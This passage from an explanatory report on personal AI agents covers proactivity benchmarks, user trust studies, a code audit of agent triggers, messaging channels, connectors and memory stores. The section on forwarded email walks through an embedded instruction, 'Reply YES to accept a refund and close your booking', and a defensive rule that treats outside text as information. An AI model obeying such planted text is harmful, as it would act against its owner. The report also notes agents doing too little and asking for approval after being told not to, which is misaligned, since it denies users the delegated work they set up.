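| Gemma 4 12B | 22.4 | 0.9 | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 0.2 | 42.1 | 0.0 |

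Opus 5 scores far higher on timing than every other model, all of which average below 20%. The harness also has a large effect. With the same weights, Opus 5 scored 41.1% in Claude Code and 62.2% in OpenClaw. GPT 5.6 Sol scored 10.0% in Codex and 25.6% in OpenClaw.

The low timing scores understate how often agents choose the right task, because an agent must also explicitly defer the other task to get credit. An agent that handles Jordan's purchase but never mentions the warranty gets none. Across all combinations, agents picked the urgent task 44.3% of the time and explicitly deferred the other 10.8% of the time. Failing to mention the warranty is still a fault, since an agent that has not recorded the postponed task may well forget it.

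The measurement is also somewhat uncertain, because the two models used as judges gave different results. The agent chose the urgent task in 31.3% of runs according to Qwen 3.8-27B and in 57.4% according to Gemini 3.8-Flash. Their judgments matched much more closely on whether a run deserved full credit, partly because few runs did. Since there were only ten scenarios, each with one timing decision, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

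The depth scores all fall between about 39% and 52%. Qwen 3.5 2B, which did very little useful work, scored only ten points below Opus 5. Better models seem to have improved much more at doing tasks than at judging how far a particular person wants them to go. Agents usually erred by doing too little. When the user had delegated execution, they made no valid attempt to execute in 77.2% of cases overall, and in 46.0% for Opus 5.

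Oh and colleagues switched off reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, in their main runs. They then tested GPT 5.6 Sol in Codex at several reasoning levels. At the highest level, task capability rose from 50.0 to 58.9 and timing from 10.0% to 17.2%, though timing peaked at a medium level. The depth score rose only from 51.2% to 53.9%. More reasoning therefore helps with finding and doing the work, but it did little to help this model match the user's preferences.

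The test did not include newer models such as Astra, which OpenAI's Dots runs on (Voorhees, 2026, *OpenAI's Dots*). The best timing score is probably now higher than 51.7%, but there do not seem to be any published results for the newer models.

### How people judge help they did not request

The same researchers also asked 30 people, mostly students, to judge agents in 14 written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help in 26.7% of answers when it delayed the person's current task or used up resources the task needed. They accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8% of answers, even when it needed correction the next morning, and were willing to spend about 20 minutes on average fixing it.

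This contrast overstates the case for overnight work. The scenarios were designed so that immediate help did damage, and the question about overnight drafts compared them with making the material from scratch. In a fairer comparison, where immediate help took ten minutes to review and threatened no deadline or resource, 64.4% of answers still favoured overnight work. One participant who preferred immediate help pointed out that a sleeping user cannot correct an agent heading in the wrong direction.

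Participants also followed four agents through a simulated week and rated their trust on a five-point scale. The agents' work was always correct, and only how far they intervened varied. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent went against a user preference it had previously respected, and rose by 1.27 when an agent went back to respecting the preference. When an agent respected the preference, went against it and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action as appropriate.

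Participants were much more willing to accept an agent that asked unnecessarily than one that acted without permission. They chose between an agent that did complete work at the wrong depth and one that did slightly incomplete work at the right depth. They picked the incomplete work 68.3% of the time when the user had demanded prior approval, but only 15.0% of the time when the user had delegated execution.

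This makes the timidity of current agents easier to defend, but timidity also has drawbacks. Suppose the traveller has told the agent to rebook any cancelled flight for up to $200 extra. If the agent finds a $120 seat at 2:20 and waits for approval, it avoids the mistake people resent most but may lose the seat. Repeated questions also annoy people. One participant stopped trusting an agent that kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to.

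The participants only read about these agents, for less than an hour. Nearly all had used agents before, and all used language models at least four days a week. The results are good evidence that permission affects trust separately from correctness, but weaker evidence about how quickly ordinary owners would forgive a real mistake.

### Longer tests with hidden needs

*VibeLifeBench* (2026), from researchers at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and at Evolvent AI, extends the test to a median of 29 simulated days. It has 200 tasks in ten areas of everyday life, such as travel, renting and home renovation. In one task, the agent plans a family's trip to Japan, and the user doesn't say outright that the mother's passport expires too soon, that the father needs a doctor's letter for his insulin, or that an email demanding a visa fee is fake.

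About a fifth of the 7,453 scripted events, such as a flight's status changing to "delayed", happen without any message to the agent. User messages and notifications still call the model at other times, so the agent could discover the delay, but only if it checks the booking while handling something else. The test therefore measures whether a running agent looks for problems, not whether it can start itself.

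Seven models ran in OpenClaw at their strongest reasoning settings. Opus 5 again scored highest, with 32.5 out of 100, and the weakest model scored 21.1. Pass rates on the proactivity checks ranged from 16.0% to 33.6%. Agents also got worse as the weeks went on. Opus 5 passed 52.0% of the checks on individual stages in the first third of a task and 37.7% in the last third.

The models wrote notes and records, but rarely in the specific, linked form that the checks required. This accounts for some of the failures, so a score of 32.5 does not mean that a user would find two-thirds of the help useless. The proactivity figures are also approximate, because the researchers categorized checks by keywords in their names. The missed silent changes are harder to excuse, because an owner would expect an agent managing a trip to check on the flight now and then.

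*π-Bench* (2026) uses a looser idea of proactivity. Its 100 tasks mostly begin with an incomplete request from one of five simulated professionals, such as a pharmacist or a law trainee. Each task has hidden intents, meaning requirements that the user has not stated. An agent can satisfy one by working it out ("completed") or by asking a well-aimed question ("inferred"). Otherwise the user eventually has to supply it. The proactivity score is

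$$\mathrm{Proc} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_{\text{completed}}| + |\mathcal{I}_{\text{inferred}}|}{|\mathcal{I}|}$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the full set of hidden intents. Oh and colleagues would not count the questions, since they treat the clarification of vague requests as a separate subject. This is one reason why the best proactivity score in *π-Bench*, 67.0% for GPT-5.4, says little about whether an agent would notice a cancelled flight.

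Models were better at finishing the work than at anticipating what the user needed. Kimi K2.5 met 61.6% of the requirements for the final work but worked out or asked about only 43.1% of the hidden intents. On legal handovers, models averaged 84.1% on completeness and 38.1% on proactivity. They could draft the document but often left it to the user to point out missing papers or the next step. Removing earlier related sessions lowered proactivity by 9.5 points and completeness by 2.5. Much of what looks like anticipation therefore depends on memory of the user's preferences.

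### What early Dots users report

Written accounts of unrequested help from Dots are more enthusiastic than the test results would suggest. Ortiz, a reporter who had rarely found a good use for an agent, set up a Dot and gave it no further input. It then began sending notifications about things it had noticed, and these "honestly amazed" Ortiz. The article gives no examples, so readers cannot tell whether the notifications involved difficult judgements or things like a forgotten bill.

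A new Dot has little access and asks for more as tasks require it. In the first days after the launch, Voorhees found that these requests felt natural and did not become annoying, which fits the participants' preference for agents that ask first. But each user gets one Dot with one long conversation, which Voorhees could not search, so earlier results were hard to find. Unrequested messages would presumably make the conversation even longer. According to Ortiz, OpenAI has since announced an activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect background work.

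Two reviewers' reports are very weak evidence of how often the help is good. They are compatible with the benchmarks because users notice a helpful message but usually can't tell when an agent has overlooked a delayed flight, while a benchmark counts both. Given the gaps in the test results, choosing unrequested work is a partial capacity by the standard set earlier.

### Where initiative appears in the code

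Tests measure what an agent does, but with open-source agents, researchers can also read the code to see which choices the programmers left to the model. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) read the code, prompts and default settings of twelve such projects. Four were companions, which present themselves as friends or partners, and four were assistants, including OpenClaw. The other four were components or served both purposes. The researchers did not run the programs, so their findings show how the software is set up but not how it behaves in practice.

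They found the same structure in both groups. Ordinary code prompts the model to act, usually through a timer or a rule about how long the user has been silent, and the model then decides what to do. The main differences are how much choice the model has and what can stop a message.

| System | What creates the occasion | What can keep the agent quiet |
|---|---|---|
| pulse (companion) | A timer that offers exploration, creation, contact or rest | The model's choice of rest, or the user's quiet mode |
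| dylan-heartbeat (companion add-on) | A set period without a message from the user | The model, if it writes `NO_ACTION` |
| Miru (companion) | A long silence or an unanswered message | Code that checks whether the user has just been active |
| Sentient (assistant) | A suggestion that a model judges useful | Code that applies a threshold and quiet hours |
| GAIA (assistant) | An explicit reminder or a tracked task | For a run started by mistake, only an instruction in the prompt |

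Unless the model writes the exact marker, dylan-heartbeat normally pushes the model's output to the user's phone. Users see only a notification with either program, but an unwanted message from Sentient suggests that the developers' checks missed a case, while one from dylan-heartbeat may mean the program is working as its developer intended.

The agents also handle refusals differently. If a user declines a game in N.E.K.O, another companion, the code lengthens the delay before the next invitation. In Leon, an assistant, a model judges whether the reply was a refusal, and if so, the code makes similar suggestions less often. GAIA relies on a prompt instruction not to repeat a declined offer, which works only if the model follows it. Miru adds the user's response to its record of the relationship, where it may affect later messages in ways the user cannot easily see.

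The assistants mostly send messages meant to be useful, while companions may make contact for the sake of the relationship. This difference matters for any needs-based measure of proactivity, because it is hard to say what need an unrequested "thinking of you" message meets or how a benchmark could mark it wrong.

### Does an agent ever start anything itself?

The audit gives some support to a sceptical argument that no agent really initiates anything:

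1. A model produces output only when a harness calls it, and the harness does so only after a trigger.
2. A person set up every trigger, either directly or by writing the software that creates it.
3. Every goal the agent pursues also comes from people, through instructions, prompts or training.
4. An action is self-initiated only if neither its trigger nor its goal traces back to somebody else.

If all four premises are true, "proactive" is just a flattering word for a program that runs later.

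In the systems that Feng and colleagues examined, triggers such as timers and idle periods come from code. Even when an OpenClaw run sets the time of its next check, a person has enabled that feature and set the limits.

The claim about goals is true only at a very general level. Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own companions. One had mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website. She knew that "waking him up was programmed", but believed the agent itself had chosen what to do next. Her feelings about it don't prove anything about the software, and nearly all the interviewees considered their companions romantic partners. But her description of the mechanism matches the code in the audit. She had supplied the timer, the tools and the remark, but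 had not told the agent to look up the school.

The definition of self-initiation is the weakest part of the argument, because it would exclude people as well. Suppose a human assistant notices the cancelled flight and finds another. An employer hired them to look after travel, an alarm clock woke them, and other people taught them what good assistants do. Most of us would still say they showed initiative if nobody had told them to check the airline. The sceptic can reply that a human assistant has aims beyond the job and could resign. This may well be an important difference, but it concerns where a person's deepest aims come from, and we can say someone showed initiative at work without answering that question.

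Delegation comes in degrees. An owner who writes "buy seat 14C on the 7:10 if it becomes free" leaves the agent almost nothing to decide. "Tell me if my flight changes" lets the agent choose how to word the message. "Anything urgent?" also lets it judge what is urgent, and pulse's timer lets it choose even what kind of activity to do. A person created the trigger in each case, but with each example that person could predict less about what the agent would do.

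An agent shows initiative only if its choices are hard to predict and also depend on information about what the person needs. A program that picked actions at random would be very hard to predict but would show no initiative. The benchmarks are meant to measure roughly whether an agent's choices depend on that information.

Proactivity-Gym offers a way to separate what triggers an agent from what the agent chooses to do. Nine models were tested in the OpenClaw harness with the same scenarios, user goals and preferences, and their timing scores ranged from 0% to 62.2%. Since these conditions were the same, the difference must come mainly from the models. Although people trained the models, the engineers who trained Opus 5 did not make individual decisions such as whether Jordan's warranty could wait until Sunday.

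The sceptic's argument about responsibility is stronger. Feng and colleagues warn that people may come to see an outcome as the agent's own decision when developers, users and a model produced it together. If dylan-heartbeat sends an unwanted message at 3 a.m., the model generated the words, but a developer made sending the default, and somebody chose how many hours of silence would trigger it.

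## Reaching the agent from anywhere, and what the agent can reach

If an agent notices the cancelled flight at 2:20 a.m. and correctly judges that it matters, it has to get a message to a sleeping traveller. It also needs access to the airline's booking system, the calendar and perhaps a payment card. People call both of these "remote access", but the first connects the agent to its user and the second connects it to other systems, and a product can be good at one and poor at the other.

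The *Channels and connectors* documentation for OpenJarvis, another personal agent, distinguishes messaging channels from data connectors. People talk to the agent through channels, while connectors give the agent read-only access to sources such as Gmail and Google Drive.

A messaging app can be both a way to contact an agent and something an agent can access. A Dot's owner can text it through iMessage, and OpenAI states that this does not give the Dot access to the owner's other conversations. By contrast, the Apple Messages plugin lets Codex and ChatGPT Work search the user's messages and send new ones on Macs with Apple's own chips, according to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026).

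With Slack, the workplace messaging service, it is easier to grant more access than intended. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* treats chatting with ChatGPT inside Slack as separate from using Slack as a source of information. But OpenAI explains that a person who connects the ChatGPT app for Slack to their account can do both, chatting in Slack and searching their Slack messages from ChatGPT. Someone who only wanted to chat in Slack may also have given ChatGPT access to years of workplace conversations.

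### The path of one message

OpenClaw's public documentation describes each step between a person's message and the agent's reply. Suppose the traveller wakes at 6:15 and writes on Telegram, "Anything that gets in before noon?"

The text goes to a channel adapter, software that connects to one messaging service and converts its messages into a common format. OpenClaw has adapters for WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and several other services.

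The harness then identifies the sender. By default, an OpenClaw agent's owner must approve unknown senders of direct messages with a code, a process called "pairing". Without a step like this, anyone who found the agent's Telegram account could give it work.

Next, the harness matches the message to an agent and a conversation, because one owner may run several agents. According to OpenClaw's *Channels & routing*, the harness first checks for a rule that names the exact person or chat, then for broader rules covering a Slack team or a whole channel, and finally for a fallback. It then builds a session key, which labels the stored context of one conversation.

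| Where the traveller writes | Session key | History the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct message on Telegram | `agent:main:main` | The main conversation |
| Direct message on WhatsApp | `agent:main:main` | The main conversation |
| A topic in a Telegram group | `agent:main:telegram:group:-1001234567890:topic:42` | That topic only |
| A thread in a Discord channel | `agent:main:discord:channel:123456:thread:987654` | That thread only |

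The key for direct messages contains no channel name, so the traveller can start on Telegram and continue on WhatsApp. By default, though, everyone the owner has approved shares that key. If the traveller's partner also writes to the agent, their messages go into the same history, and the agent could reveal one person's plans to the other. Owners can change a setting to keep each person's messages separate.

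The harness loads the history, calls the model and runs the usual tool loop. It sends the answer back through the channel the message came from. The model doesn't choose the channel, which removes one way for a private answer to end up in a group chat.

An unrequested alert isn't a reply to a message, so the agent needs another way to choose where to send it. OpenClaw records the last route used in the main session. If the owner's partner wrote most recently, a 2:20 a.m. alert sent by that route could go to the wrong phone. To prevent this, OpenClaw identifies the owner and ignores other people's messages when it updates the route. It can do this only if the list of allowed senders names exactly one person, so a couple who are both on the list aren't protected.

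### Same identity, same memory, same authority

An agent is independent of its channels if it meets three conditions. The same agent answers on every channel and recognizes the same owner (identity). It can use what the owner told it on one channel when they switch to another (memory). The owner can get it to do the same things from every channel (authority).

The system has to link the traveller's Telegram account number, Slack workplace login and phone number to the same person. For Dots, the owner enters a phone number in the ChatGPT app and pastes in a verification code. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* that this took him less than a minute. After that, the Dot can exchange texts only with its owner.

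A Dot's owner may have more than one OpenAI assistant to choose from in Slack. OpenAI's help index *ChatGPT* describes @ChatGPT in Slack and Teams as the organization's assistant, with its own company connections. Someone who messages it instead of their Dot shouldn't expect the same memory or access.

OpenAI designed Dots to share memory across channels. Keverenge reports that a Dot carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Teams. Sood (2026) reports in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* that texting works the same way and keeps the same connected plugins. By these accounts Dots pass all three tests for ordinary chat, but the accounts are launch coverage and no one seems to have checked them independently. There are small exceptions. For example, Voorhees could not start a voice chat using the Dot's phone number.

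OpenClaw passes the identity test once the owner has paired each account. It passes the memory test for direct messages but not for groups, which have separate histories unless the owner changes the setting. Most owners probably want separate histories, since other people in a group could otherwise ask the agent about private conversations.

OpenClaw fails the authority test by design. Even when a WhatsApp message joins the main conversation, the harness applies a separate policy on tools and sandboxing (running tools in a restricted environment) from the one it uses for messages typed at the owner's machine. Depending on the settings, a request that works on the computer may not work from the phone. This is a reasonable precaution, because anyone who picks up an unlocked phone can write from the owner's account.

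An agent may also still recognize its owner after a change of adapter but lose past conversations. According to OpenClaw, when users move from BlueBubbles, an older way of connecting to iMessage, to the newer adapter, approvals for known senders carry over but conversations stored under BlueBubbles session keys do not. Direct messages in the main conversation presumably survive, because their key doesn't include a channel.

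It is harder to judge whether Muse shares memory between its app and email. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* that Muse launched on iPhones, Android phones and the web, with support for Meta's AI glasses to follow, and that it remembers preferences across sessions. Muse has since gained its own email address. Its memory across sessions suggests that the app and email share memory, but doesn't establish it.

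| | Dots | Muse | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | ChatGPT, Slack, Teams; texting and email on some plans | Phone app, web, email | WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal, iMessage and others |
| Same identity | Yes, through the ChatGPT account or a verified number | Probably, through the Muse account | Yes, once the owner has paired each account |
| Same memory | Yes, by OpenAI's design | Across sessions; unclear across channels | In direct messages, not in groups |
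| Same authority | Same plugins by text, less by email | Unclear | Separate rules for outside messages |

A channel can appear in an announcement well before most people can use it. The current Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post for Dots lists text messages alongside Slack and Teams. On launch day, however, *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that texting would come later. Texting arrived on 28 October as a beta for Pro subscribers in the United States. Email followed on 8 December for Pro and Business customers, with an Enterprise preview that is off by default. Neither release included Plus subscribers.

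### Whose instruction is a forwarded email?

Because a Dot has its own email address, its owner can forward it a message or copy it into a conversation without connecting a whole inbox. *ChatGPT Dots Just Got Their Own Email Addresses* (Quintet, 2026) reports that personal accounts get an address ending in `@dotmail.com`. Muse and Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, already had their own addresses.

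Suppose the traveller forwards the airline's email and adds, "Find me something that arrives before noon." The traveller sent the whole message, but the airline wrote part of it, including the line "Reply YES to accept a refund and close your booking." An agent that followed this line would give up the traveller's claim to another seat.

OpenAI lets only the owner assign a Dot tasks by email (Sharma, 2026, *OpenAI is giving ChatGPT Dots their own email addresses*). This rule doesn't determine which sentences the Dot should treat as instructions when the owner's message contains someone else's text.

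Grok Bot's rule is more exact. Its Auto Review feature checks each action before the agent takes it and considers what the user asked for in their own messages. Text from elsewhere, such as an email or a web page, doesn't count as the user's request (xAI's *Use Grok Bot*). Under this rule, "arrives before noon" is an instruction, and "Reply YES" is only information about the airline's offer. This also matters for security, because an attacker can plant instructions in an email.

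The rule helps less when the owner forwards a message without comment. Suppose the email reads "Please pay the attached invoice by Friday." The owner hasn't said whether to pay the invoice, check it or file it, so a careful agent would compare it with earlier ones and ask before paying.

Replies raise a similar problem because they go to other people. A Dot can answer the original sender and anyone in the "To" or "CC" fields, but it can't start a new email to anyone except its owner. It may send a reply without approval if automated checks confirm that the response and the recipients match the original email. Owners can ask for a draft instead.

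A Dot also cannot act on other people's replies. If the owner copies it into a thread to find a meeting time and a colleague answers "Thursday works", the owner has to forward that answer before the Dot can use it. The restriction prevents a lot of misuse, but it also makes the Dot much less convenient for arranging meetings.

The new address would not have helped the Dot find the cancellation at 2 a.m. The airline wrote to the traveller's ordinary inbox, which a Dot cannot read through its own address. The traveller would have had to connect that inbox separately or set up automatic forwarding.

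A working channel doesn't guarantee a timely answer, either. According to xAI, a request for approval in Grok Bot waits if the user is in the chat, but expires after about ten minutes if a routine or an event started the work. If the agent found a seat and asked for approval at 2:25, the request would expire at about 2:35, more than three and a half hours before the traveller woke up. Some limit makes sense, since the seat or the fare may be gone by morning. But a user who wants the agent to make purchases overnight has to approve them in advance or be woken by the phone.

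Messaging to and from an agent is mature by the standard used here, because millions of people can do it and it mostly fails for familiar reasons, such as a lost phone signal or an expired login. The ability to tell whose words count in a shared thread is partial. OpenAI handles this mainly through rules that stop other people's words from starting any work.

### Cloud computers and connectors

An agent in the cloud can keep working while the traveller's laptop is closed. According to Keverenge, each Dot has its own browser and virtual computer, a simulated machine running in a data centre.

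Muse also runs on a virtual machine. Each user has a separate one that holds both the agent and that person's data, so one person's agent can't reach another's. A system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. It treats reading and writing as separate permissions, gives each a time limit, and pauses for approval before any consequential action. Constantin judged this more carefully thought out than the usual launch assurances, though the account describes Meta's design and not a test of it.

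An agent with a browser can use the airline's website much as a person would, so the airline doesn't have to build anything new. This works only if the site doesn't block the agent. OpenAI publishes instructions for website owners who want to allow ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, which suggests that some sites' defences against automated visitors block it.

A connector sends requests directly to a service's software instead of using its web pages. With OpenAI's iCloud Calendar plugin, for example, ChatGPT can find, create and change events. The matching Mail plugin can search messages, manage drafts and send email. Voorhees had been using Google Calendar more, mainly because getting a Dot to work with iCloud was too much trouble, and set up the new calendar plugin immediately.

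Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps this way, but their access to some of them may be limited. For example, a connector may be able to read a calendar but not change it.

Connecting an app does not override its existing restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's own settings control how it uses an app once access exists, but cannot extend that access or override an employer's policy. If $S$ is the set of actions the service allows for the connected account, $W$ the set the employer allows and $P$ the set the user's ChatGPT settings allow, then the agent can take only the actions in

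$$A = S \cap W \cap P$$

A worker who cannot open the finance team's Slack channel therefore can't read it through ChatGPT. The formula also explains a common frustration, which is that changing $P$ to allow everything has no effect if the obstacle is in $S$ or $W$, and the user may not be able to see which.

### Passwords and payment

To rebook the flight, the agent has to use the traveller's airline account. The crudest method is for the traveller to paste the password into the chat, where it enters the model's context and may remain in the transcript. Agent developers have mostly moved to delegated sign-in, in which another program holds the login and uses it for the agent.

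Dots can now sign in to websites through ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password, according to Ortiz. Meta says it keeps stored passwords and card details hidden from Muse. The iCloud plugins require an app-specific password, which the owner can cancel without changing the main password.

Delegated sign-in hides the password from the model but still lets the agent use the account. The agent could misunderstand the traveller and cancel the hotel as well, so the permissions described above have to limit what it does once signed in.

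Payment works in much the same way. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, with purchase protections. In ChatGPT's Wallet feature, users save a card and approve each purchase. OpenAI opened Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States on 2 December.

A one-time card gives tighter control. The card issuer creates a number that works for a single purchase, often up to a set amount, so a shop or an agent cannot charge it again. This would also help with the retried run that buys a second ticket. If the harness saved the card number with the job and reused it after a crash, the second payment would fail even if the airline's system accepted the duplicate booking. This protection would not work if the harness requested a new card for each attempt.

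Many useful jobs need all of these connections as well as a channel. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. It needs a record of the purchase, access to the shop's website (probably with a login) and a way to reach the owner.

### Using the owner's own computer

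Some things exist only on the owner's machine, such as unsynced files or a program with no online version. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT needs the owner's permission to control a Mac through Screen Recording, which lets it see the display, and Accessibility, which lets it click and type. To use the owner's Chrome browser, it needs an extension that has its own permissions.

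Voorhees ran into three limits with a Dot in October 2026. It could connect to only one Mac at a time, the ChatGPT app had to be open on that Mac, and the owner had to grant access from the Mac itself. Voorhees has one Mac on a desk and two others that run scripts. From a laptop in a coffee shop, Voorhees could have the Dot change a script on one of those two only after connecting to that Mac some other way, authorizing the Dot there, and switching back to the laptop. This might be impossible on a bad connection.

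The third limit is the most awkward, because the owner needs remote access to the computer before the agent can have it. Muse can get around this by joining Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices in a private network, where it appears as one more device. OpenAI does not seem to have announced an end to any of the three limits by early December, but it updates the app often, so some may have eased without much notice.

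Coding agents have a related feature that lets a person reach the agent remotely while it stays on their own machine. With Codex, a programmer can scan a QR code and then follow the work from a phone, including screenshots, test results and requests for approval. The computer has to stay awake, online and running Codex, according to OpenAI's notes as reposted by Devicebase. At launch, a phone could connect only to Codex on a Mac. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* (2026), an update on 21 May 2026 let Codex keep using a Mac after the screen locks. Administrators can turn this feature off, and the Mac still has to stay awake.

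Local tasks in Anthropic's Claude desktop app also depend on the owner's computer, but its cloud tasks do not. With either company, the programmer has to choose between an agent that can use everything on their computer and one that keeps running when that computer loses power.

### Why the agent's reach is less dependable

Channels can substitute for one another, but the connections in a task usually can't. Suppose the traveller has three channels, and each works 95% of the time. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one works is

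$$1 - (1 - 0.95)^3 \approx 0.9999$$

Rebooking the flight might need four connections, namely the inbox, the airline account, the calendar and the payment card. If each of these also works 95% of the time, the chance that all four do is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

The 95% is only an illustration, and real failures are often linked. For example, an outage at OpenAI could stop a Dot from answering both in ChatGPT and by text. But the difference helps explain why an agent can be easy to reach and still fail to finish the job.

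Connections to large services such as Gmail and Slack are mature. When one fails, the cause is usually an expired login or a missing permission, and the agent can report it. Operating websites and the owner's computer through the screen only partly works, because an agent can click the wrong thing without detecting the mistake. Even Alibaba's phone agent, whose strong results were described earlier, fails about one task in thirteen, and a person has to catch those failures.

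## Updating knowledge through stored memory

To book the right seat, the traveller's agent needs to know the airline's current rebooking rule, the traveller's preferences and how to fill in the booking form. The harness has to supply this information as text in the context window, and there are three ways to get it.

The agent can look up a fact at its source whenever it needs it. If it opens the airline's page on cancelled flights, its information is as current as the page, but the agent keeps none of it after the session ends.

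An AI system can keep a fact between sessions by saving it as text and reading it back later. For example, it can save a note that a traveller hates tight connections, a preference that no website lists.

An agent can also save a method. For example, it might discover after a failed search that a booking form hides some flights until the user ticks a box. If it records this and does better next time, it has learned a skill. Checking a saved method is much harder than checking whether a saved fact is true, because the method is good only if it makes later tasks go better.

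*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark covered below, describes all learning by an agent with one expression:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $s$ is everything the harness stores outside the weights $\theta$, $e$ is new experience such as results and feedback, and $U$ is the process that turns experience into an update. In most deployed agents, only $s$ changes (the next section covers changing $\theta$).

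*Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (Pattichis and Dovrolis, 2026) reserves the word "learning" for a memory that consolidates, forgets and reorganizes as well as grows. By that definition, a system that only adds saved facts to $s$ is accumulating rather than learning.

### How a note gets written, tidied and found

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe the full cycle for Spark, a memory service made by their employer, The Memory Company.

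In this set-up, the agent writes to memory only after a task has ended. The harness shows the model the finished conversation and the result, and prompts it for one rule in "when–then" form. For the traveller, this might be "When a flight is cancelled and there is a fixed appointment, then sort by arrival time before price." The harness discards any earlier writes, so a confident mistake can't enter the store before the outcome is known. Each note also includes a question that a future agent might search with, because later searches are matched against it.

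Spark then consolidates the notes. It rejects malicious or low-value ones and merges duplicates into the existing note as extra evidence. Background jobs remove decayed notes, reconcile conflicts and derive general rules from groups of similar notes.

To find a note again, the agent searches the store. Many systems do this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small model computes one list for the query $q$ and one for each note $d$, and the harness returns the few notes with the highest scores:

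$$s(d,q) = e(d)^{\top} u(q)$$

Finally, the agent reports whether the notes it found were useful, which raises or lowers their rank in later searches. The agent can also add to an incomplete note, but it may not weaken a rule that Spark has marked as verified. If its experience conflicts with such a rule, it must save a separate note about the conflict.

A good time to consolidate notes is when nobody is waiting for an answer. Researchers call such work "sleep-time compute". A job scheduled for 3 a.m. could have the model merge three of the day's notes about the same trip and work out in advance which flights arrive before noon. Suppose this takes 100,000 input tokens and shortens every later run from 5,000 tokens to 3,000. After 50 runs, or just over a day of half-hourly heartbeats, the job will have saved as many tokens as it used. It is less clear whether the notes also get better. Tablan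 and colleagues did not test Spark with its background jobs switched off, so their results don't show how much the jobs contribute.

### Plain notes and searchable stores

The simplest memory is a text file that the model keeps rewriting and reads in full each time. The main alternative is a searchable store of many short facts. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares these two methods with giving the model the whole history and with letting a coding agent search that history.

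The researchers built 200 simulated users from more than a million anonymized records of real social-media activity. Each user had a history of roughly 400,000 tokens across six services, including Instagram, a chatbot and a calendar. The tasks included answering questions, ranking posts and replying to friends. The table shows some results for GPT-5.5 with the commercial product Mem0 as the searchable store.

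| | Whole history | Text notes | Mem0 | Agent search (Codex) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per query | 417,200 | 5,300 | 3,600 | 131,600 |
| Overall score (%) | 53.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| Tracking changed preferences (%) | 73.1 | 79.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 |
| Finding a half-remembered item (%) | 48.8 | 6.2 | 25.7 | 55.6 |

Text notes used about 1% of the tokens that the whole history did and scored four points lower overall. At $2 per million input tokens, a query costs about one cent with notes and 83 cents with the whole history. The notes did best on changed preferences, presumably because the model had revised them as the user's interests shifted. They were nearly useless for finding a particular old post because they no longer contained the details.

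Even with unlimited access to the records, the best of the eight systems tested, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, scored only 53.7%. Some of the unsolved tasks, such as predicting which post a user will like next, are hard for reasons that have little to do with memory.

Rewriting notes also loses information. Each update dropped or rephrased about 14% of the lines. When files were limited to 2,048 tokens, 63% of the facts survived to the end in some form, compared with 83% at 4,096 tokens and 91% at 8,192. But the larger files barely improved the overall score, so lost facts explain only part of the failures.

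### Skill files

A skill file stores a method. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), each skill is a folder with written instructions, prompts and sometimes short programs. The system starts with five basic skills, such as web search, and adds to them as follows:

1. A router picks the skill that best fits the task, or the system writes a new one if nothing fits.
2. The model carries out the task with that skill.
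3. A second model compares the answer with the correct one, and the harness updates the skill's success rate.
4. After a failure, a model reads the log, identifies the skill most responsible and rewrites its files. If that skill has failed too often, the system redesigns it or creates a new one.
5. The system tests the changed skill on an invented example and restores the old version if the test fails.

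Picking the right skill is hard because two skills can share most of their vocabulary and do different things. On 140 test queries, word matching ranked the right skill first 32% of the time, and a general embedding model did so 54% of the time. A router trained to predict whether a skill would work reached 60%. On complete tasks, though, the router scored only 80% to the embedding model's 79%.

The full system was more accurate than a version that could choose and run skills but never improve them. Both used Gemini-3.1-Flash. On GAIA, a set of questions that need browsing and other tools, accuracy on unseen questions was 66.0% with skill improvement and 52.3% without. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, it was 38.7% and 17.9%.

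The GAIA test had only 65 questions, so the difference there is about nine answers. Most skills refined on GAIA also went unused in the test because the new questions were too different. Humanity's Last Exam groups its questions by subject, and a skill refined on one biology question often helped with another. A skill for rebooking with one airline should therefore help with that airline's next cancellation, but may not help with a hotel reservation.

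### An old rule and a new one

Suppose the agent handled an earlier cancellation and saved the note "After a cancellation, passengers can move to partner airlines' flights for free." Eight months later, the airline starts charging $180 for partner seats. At 2:20 a.m. the agent finds two seats, one on a partner's flight arriving at 11:10 and one on the airline's own flight arriving at 11:30. If the agent relies on the note, it picks the partner's flight and the traveller gets an unexpected $180 bill.

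Search will probably return the old note, because it matches the question almost perfectly. *PACMI* (2026) makes this point about memory in general, since a stale note can remain highly relevant. Nothing in the similarity score above depends on whether the rule is still in force. A date on the note helps a little. If the airline changes this rule about once a year, at random times, the chance that an eight-month-old note is out of date is

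$$1 - e^{-8/12} \approx 0.49$$

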